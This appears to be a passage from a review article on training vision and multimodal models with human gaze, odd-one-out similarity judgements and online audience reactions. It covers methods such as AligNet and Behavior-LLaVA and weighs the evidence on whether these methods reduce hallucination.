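The fairest test of gaze compares the prior with no gaze, because the larger model wrote both sets of examples in one stage. Gaze improved accuracy by 1.1 points after fine-tuning, but the advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. The model trained without gaze may have learned the same skills by practising on a much larger set of questions.

The model trained without gaze also moved closer to human gaze during reinforcement learning, from 0.71 to 0.99, although the reward did not include gaze. People often look at the parts of an image that any successful method needs, so a model can come to resemble people just by getting better at the task.

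Gaze did make a lasting improvement in how well the reasoning matched the image. GPT-6.1 Sol checked one randomly chosen point per answer, and the claim attached to it, in answers to 1,500 questions. After reinforcement learning, the claim was true and the point was on or near the right object in 74.9% of cases with the prior and 70.5% without gaze. Two people who checked 100 answers agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 86% and 84% of them.

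This is the study's closest measure of hallucination, but it combines false claims with badly placed points. The share of well-placed points alone rose by almost as much, from 79.8% to 84.1%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from more accurate pointing, with little change in how often the model makes false claims.

The model trained with gaze also explored more of the image and divided the task into steps more often, while the one trained without it spent more effort checking an answer it had already reached. The two were equally accurate, so neither approach was clearly better for these tasks. Copying the human process in full made the model worse, while using that process as a guide improved the evidence the model cited more than its answers.

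## Training on similarity judgements and audience reactions

Researchers have also used human judgements about which images are most alike to change how a vision model represents images, and have trained a multimodal model to predict, as text, the reactions that pictures and videos get online. Both kinds of behaviour data made models more human-like on some tests, but the only result that directly concerns hallucination is slightly unfavourable.

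### The odd-one-out task

People find it hard to rate how similar two images are on a scale of one to ten, and they use such scales inconsistently. Psychologists therefore often show someone three images and ask which is the odd one out. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. The public dataset THINGS contains 4.7 million of these choices, which 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects.

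To compare such choices with a vision model, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, start from the vector $z_i$ that the model produces for each image $i$. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their vectors, $S_{ij} = z_i^\top z_j$. For a triplet of images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the model's probability of choosing $a$ and $b$ as the most similar pair is

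$$P(a,b) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab}/\tau)}{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)+\exp(S_{jk}/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities depend on differences in similarity. The formula extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to three. The loss is $-\log P$ for the pair that the person's choice implies.

Suppose the images show a lizard, a dog and a leaf, and a person picks the leaf as the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that an ordinary image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Its similarities might be 3 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and leaf. With $\tau = 1$, the probability of the human choice is

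$$P(\text{lizard},\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.11$$

and the loss is 2.17. Training lowers the loss by moving the lizard's vector towards the dog's and away from the leaf's. If the similarities for lizard and leaf and for lizard and dog change places, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

A single choice doesn't show how close the decision was. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a statistical model of the THINGS data to estimate how likely people are to give each of the three answers. If the estimates are 70%, 20% and 10%, the loss is lowest when the vision model gives the same probabilities, not when it puts 100% on the most likely answer. The vision model can then learn how unsure people are as well as what they usually choose.

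### AligNet

With only 1,854 photographs, THINGS is too small to retrain a large vision model safely. AligNet, the method that Muttenthaler and colleagues developed, uses it to train a teacher, which then labels many more images:

1. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, an image encoder that learned from pictures and captions, much like CLIP. The researchers keep it fixed and fit a matrix and an offset that transform its vectors to match the human choices. A penalty stops the transformation from disturbing which images are close neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rises from 44.2% to 61.7%.
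2. The teacher produces vectors for about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a program groups them into clusters.
3. The program builds 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplies the probabilities of the three answers.
4. Other vision models, called students, learn to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty discourages them from moving far from their original weights.

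To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. The table gives the range of agreement with the majority choice for seven students. Random guessing would match the majority choice 33% of the time.

| Images in the triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human-to-human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
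| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The biggest gains were on triplets from three different categories, the kind that THINGS contains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of two multimodal language models evaluated on the same test, scored 61.3% on these triplets without AligNet training.

Some of the improvement came from copying a stronger model rather than from the human judgements. ViT-B, an image classifier, scored 36.1% on triplets from different categories. Learning from a teacher model not fitted to human choices raised this to 56.2%, and learning from the fitted teacher raised it to 67.7%. For a small version of SigLIP, the scores were 46.9%, 51.7% and 68.5%, so the human data accounted for more of the gain. Fitting only a matrix and an offset to this model's own vectors gave 68.2%, almost as good as training on 10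 million triplets. The gap was wider on triplets from a single category, where the model scored 60.9% with the full training and 57.7% with the simpler fit.

#### How a model can exceed human reliability

After AligNet training, the student models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did on two of the three kinds of triplet. This is possible because the researchers compare a model with the majority of all five people, but measure human reliability by leaving out one person and checking whether that person's choice matches the majority of the other four.

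Suppose four people pick the leaf and one picks the dog. Each of the four matches the majority of the others, and the fifth does not, so human reliability for this triplet is 80%. A model that picks the leaf scores 100%.

Individual tastes and careless mistakes lower the human figure, so 62% is not an upper limit for models. A model trained on thousands of people's choices can predict the typical answer without sharing any one person's quirks. A model that exceeds 62% predicts the group's choice better than a typical member does, but it doesn't necessarily see the images more accurately.

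#### From similarity to hallucination

Other results from the same experiments relate more closely to hallucination. When models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that vision models tend to misclassify. A model that recognises objects more reliably is less likely to name the wrong one. After training, the student models were also less certain on triplets that took people longer to judge. Before training, this relationship was almost absent for the harder kinds of triplet.

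But these vision models don't write answers, and Muttenthaler and colleagues report no test of hallucination in generated text. Many multimodal language models already use SigLIP as their encoder, so a version aligned with AligNet could in principle replace it. The connector and language model would probably need retraining to work with its altered vectors.

The replacement might not help. AligNet tends to move images of the same category closer together, which may make a car easier to recognise but could make a red car harder to distinguish from a blue one. The training also doesn't change the language model's own tendencies, such as filling in details that the encoder did not record.

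### Judging similarity by a stated feature

An overall similarity judgement doesn't record what a person was comparing. Two photographs may have the same lighting but different objects. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (July 2026), Wang, Nitzan and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out based on a stated feature, such as colour, pose or background.

The researchers generated the images because random photographs usually differ too much or in too few ways. A language model wrote variations of a prompt, and image generators produced a triplet of related pictures. Other models proposed features on which the pictures might differ. Five people judged each combination of triplet and feature, and the researchers dropped a combination if at least three couldn't make a judgement. The final dataset has 24,342 triplets, about ten features per triplet and just over a million votes.

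Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that produces vectors instead of text. It receives two images and a feature, and gives a similarity score. The same formula as before turns the three scores for a triplet into probabilities, and the loss compares these with the shares of human votes. This method does not use a teacher model as AligNet does, because there are enough human votes to train the model directly.

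The finished metric agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 64.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50.5% for DreamSim, an older metric that ignores the stated feature. Two randomly chosen annotators agreed with each other 67.5% of the time. A model could exceed that rate by always choosing the majority answer. If votes split 60 to 40, such a model would agree with 60% of annotators, while two annotators would agree with each other 52% of the time.

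On images from 17 other editing and graphics programs, the metric still scored 10 points below the level of agreement between people, while the best existing model was 15.8 points below. The metric also has trouble separating a feature from the object. When it was used to compare the number of objects in other images with a picture of two ducks, it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things.

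Wang and colleagues suggest using the metric as feedback for models that edit or generate images. They report no experiment on whether it makes written answers more accurate. The duck example is a reason for caution because wrong counts are a common type of hallucination.

#### Social situations in video

Similarity judgements can also capture details that short captions omit. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) had 245 people make 49,484 odd-one-out choices among 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They used these choices to train several vision models, changing less than 2% of the parameters. One loss brought the two clips that people considered similar closer together than either was to the odd one out. Another matched the overall pattern of distances between clips to people's judgements.

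Training on human choices raised the video model V-JEPA 2's squared correlation with human similarity judgements on 50 new clips from 0.086 to 0.172. Inconsistency in the human judgements limited the achievable score to about 0.213. A language model that compared one-sentence captions of the clips scored 0.134. When Garcia and Isik trained a video model on those caption similarities instead of human choices, the video model scored only 0.123. The human choices seem to contain visual or social information that the captions lacked. These models also produce vectors rather than descriptions, so the result can't show whether a multimodal language model would describe the clips more truthfully.

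### Predicting comments, likes and replays

Collecting odd-one-out choices requires an experiment, but online platforms already record how audiences react to pictures and videos. Singh, S I and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs* to train Behavior-LLaVA, a multimodal model that predicts how people will respond to an image or video.

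The data came from two Reddit forums, r/pics and r/videos, and from YouTube:

- **Reddit:** the researchers collected 5 million images and videos with their upvotes and top comments. They removed old posts, duplicates, adult content, bot posts, very short comments and posts with fewer than two comments. They also dropped long videos and lost about half of the remaining ones because these were no longer public. This left 400,000 images and 80,000 videos.
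- **YouTube:** they started from 2.2 million videos and excluded several categories, including music, gaming, news and videos not in English. They kept videos with more than 10,000 views and took the most-liked comments. About 250,000 videos remained.

The combined dataset, BLIFT, has 730,000 images and videos. Training on unfiltered data also improved the model, but by less.

In each example, the model must describe the content and then predict the audience's reaction. For a video, the input includes the title and a transcript of any speech. The target answer begins with a description of each scene, which LLaVA and other programs generated. It then gives the percentage of viewers who liked the video, up to five popular comments, and a replay value for each scene, which shows the parts viewers watched again. Training uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

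Singh and colleagues started from LLaMA-VID, a 13-billion-parameter video model, and mixed the new examples in equal parts with its original training data. They trained only the vision encoder. They also trained a control model, Ad-LLaVA, on the same images, videos and generated descriptions but without the audience reactions.

#### Large gains on emotion, almost none on objects

Singh and colleagues tested the model on 46 tasks from 26 datasets. The table shows four results for which the model had no further training on the task. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for objects in videos, where they are average precision.

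| Task | LLaMA-VID | Control without reactions | Behavior-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in television clips | 27.2 | 27.3 | 51.0 |
| Emotions conveyed by abstract paintings | 43.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| Objects in videos | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Questions about actions in videos | 58.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 |

The control barely improved on LLaMA-VID, so extra images and machine-written descriptions can't explain the gains on emotion. But when Singh and colleagues trained the models directly on the television clips, the difference shrank to 3.7 percentage points (75.6% against 79.3%). Some of the other reported gains sound larger than they are because the starting scores were low. On one test of predicting which images people remember, a 160% improvement meant a rise in correlation from 0.05 to 0.13.

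The reactions made almost no difference on objects and actions, which most hallucination tests check. This is likely because comments often express how people felt.

#### Which reactions helped

Singh and colleagues also trained separate versions on each kind of behaviour. One version in the table was trained on 10,000 images with records of which objects attract people's gaze. The television scores are from models with further training on the television task, and the other scores are from models without it.

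| Training data | Emotions in television clips | Emotions in photographs | Questions about actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 45.2 | 58.9 |
| Gaze on objects | 76.4 | 48.0 | 57.9 |
| Likes and views | 76.2 | 47.1 | 58.2 |
| Titles | 78.1 | 48.1 | 58.4 |
| Comments | 79.1 | 49.6 | 59.0 |
| All of BLIFT | 79.3 | 50.4 | 59.2 |

Most of the gain comes from comments, and little comes from likes or views. Titles helped more than likes, even though they come from the person who posted the video, not the audience. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on what people write about images, whether or not it is a reaction. The control can't rule this out because a machine wrote its descriptions.

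Adding more replay data helped with a different kind of task, raising the model's score for finding a described moment in a video from 33.1 to 35.2 and its score for detecting highlights from 32.7 to 34.9. This makes sense, because replay values show which parts of a video viewers found interesting.

Singh and colleagues tried several mixtures of reaction data and ordinary training data, and found that more accurate prediction of audience reactions did not always come with better understanding of the content. The mixture that led to the best predictions of both comments and likes produced an average gain of 5.5% on six understanding tasks, the smallest of any mixture. Training on equal parts of each kind of data led to less accurate predictions but a gain of 12.6%.

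### What popularity rewards besides accuracy

A like is a reaction to a picture or video, not to a description of it, so likes for a photograph of a cat don't show whether a caption that mentions a dog is wrong. Votes on public comparison sites at least compare two answers, though voters sometimes miss errors.

The number of likes also depends on things other than the picture, such as how well known the channel is, when the post appeared and how many people the platform showed it to. Behavior-LLaVA can receive the channel and time of posting as input, so it may predict some of the response without using the image. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their data may reflect the platforms' recommendation algorithms and the kinds of people who comment.

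Another problem is that comments can be popular without being accurate, as they are often jokes, personal stories or expressions of support. In one training example, a viewer of a sports-drink advert writes that a niece has taken up gymnastics because of the athlete in it. The model cannot learn about the niece from the video, but the loss still rewards it for producing such a comment. This is acceptable when a user asks for imaginary comments, but the model may also add unsupported details when a user asks for a description, much as imitating better-informed writers can teach a model to guess.

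In one test, Singh and colleagues asked GPT-4V to score detailed image captions from 1 to 10 for correctness, detail and quality. The correctness score was meant to cover hallucinations.

| Model | Correctness | Detail | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-VID | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Control without reactions | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Behavior-LLaVA | 7.3 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

Behavior-LLaVA's captions were richer and scored higher for quality, but scored slightly lower for correctness than the other two models' captions. The difference in correctness is small enough to be due to chance, and an overall score from a judge model does not measure how often a model hallucinates. Similarly, LLaVA-RLHF's answers had become more informative without a clear drop in hallucination. The quality score also favoured engaging and imaginative captions, which popular comments may well teach a model to write.

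One of the paper's sample captions, for highlights of the 2022 World Cup final, describes the penalty shootout as ending with a save by Argentina's goalkeeper. The shootout actually ended when Gonzalo Montiel scored for Argentina. A caption can score highly for detail despite this kind of error. A single example can't show whether audience data caused the mistake.

The effect of these methods on hallucination rates is therefore unmeasured. Greater similarity to human judgements or reactions does not show that a model hallucinates less. Other researchers could measure the effect, since the AligNet encoders and the BLIFT dataset are both public. For Behavior-LLaVA, the most useful test would compare its hallucination rate with the control's, using captions of similar length.
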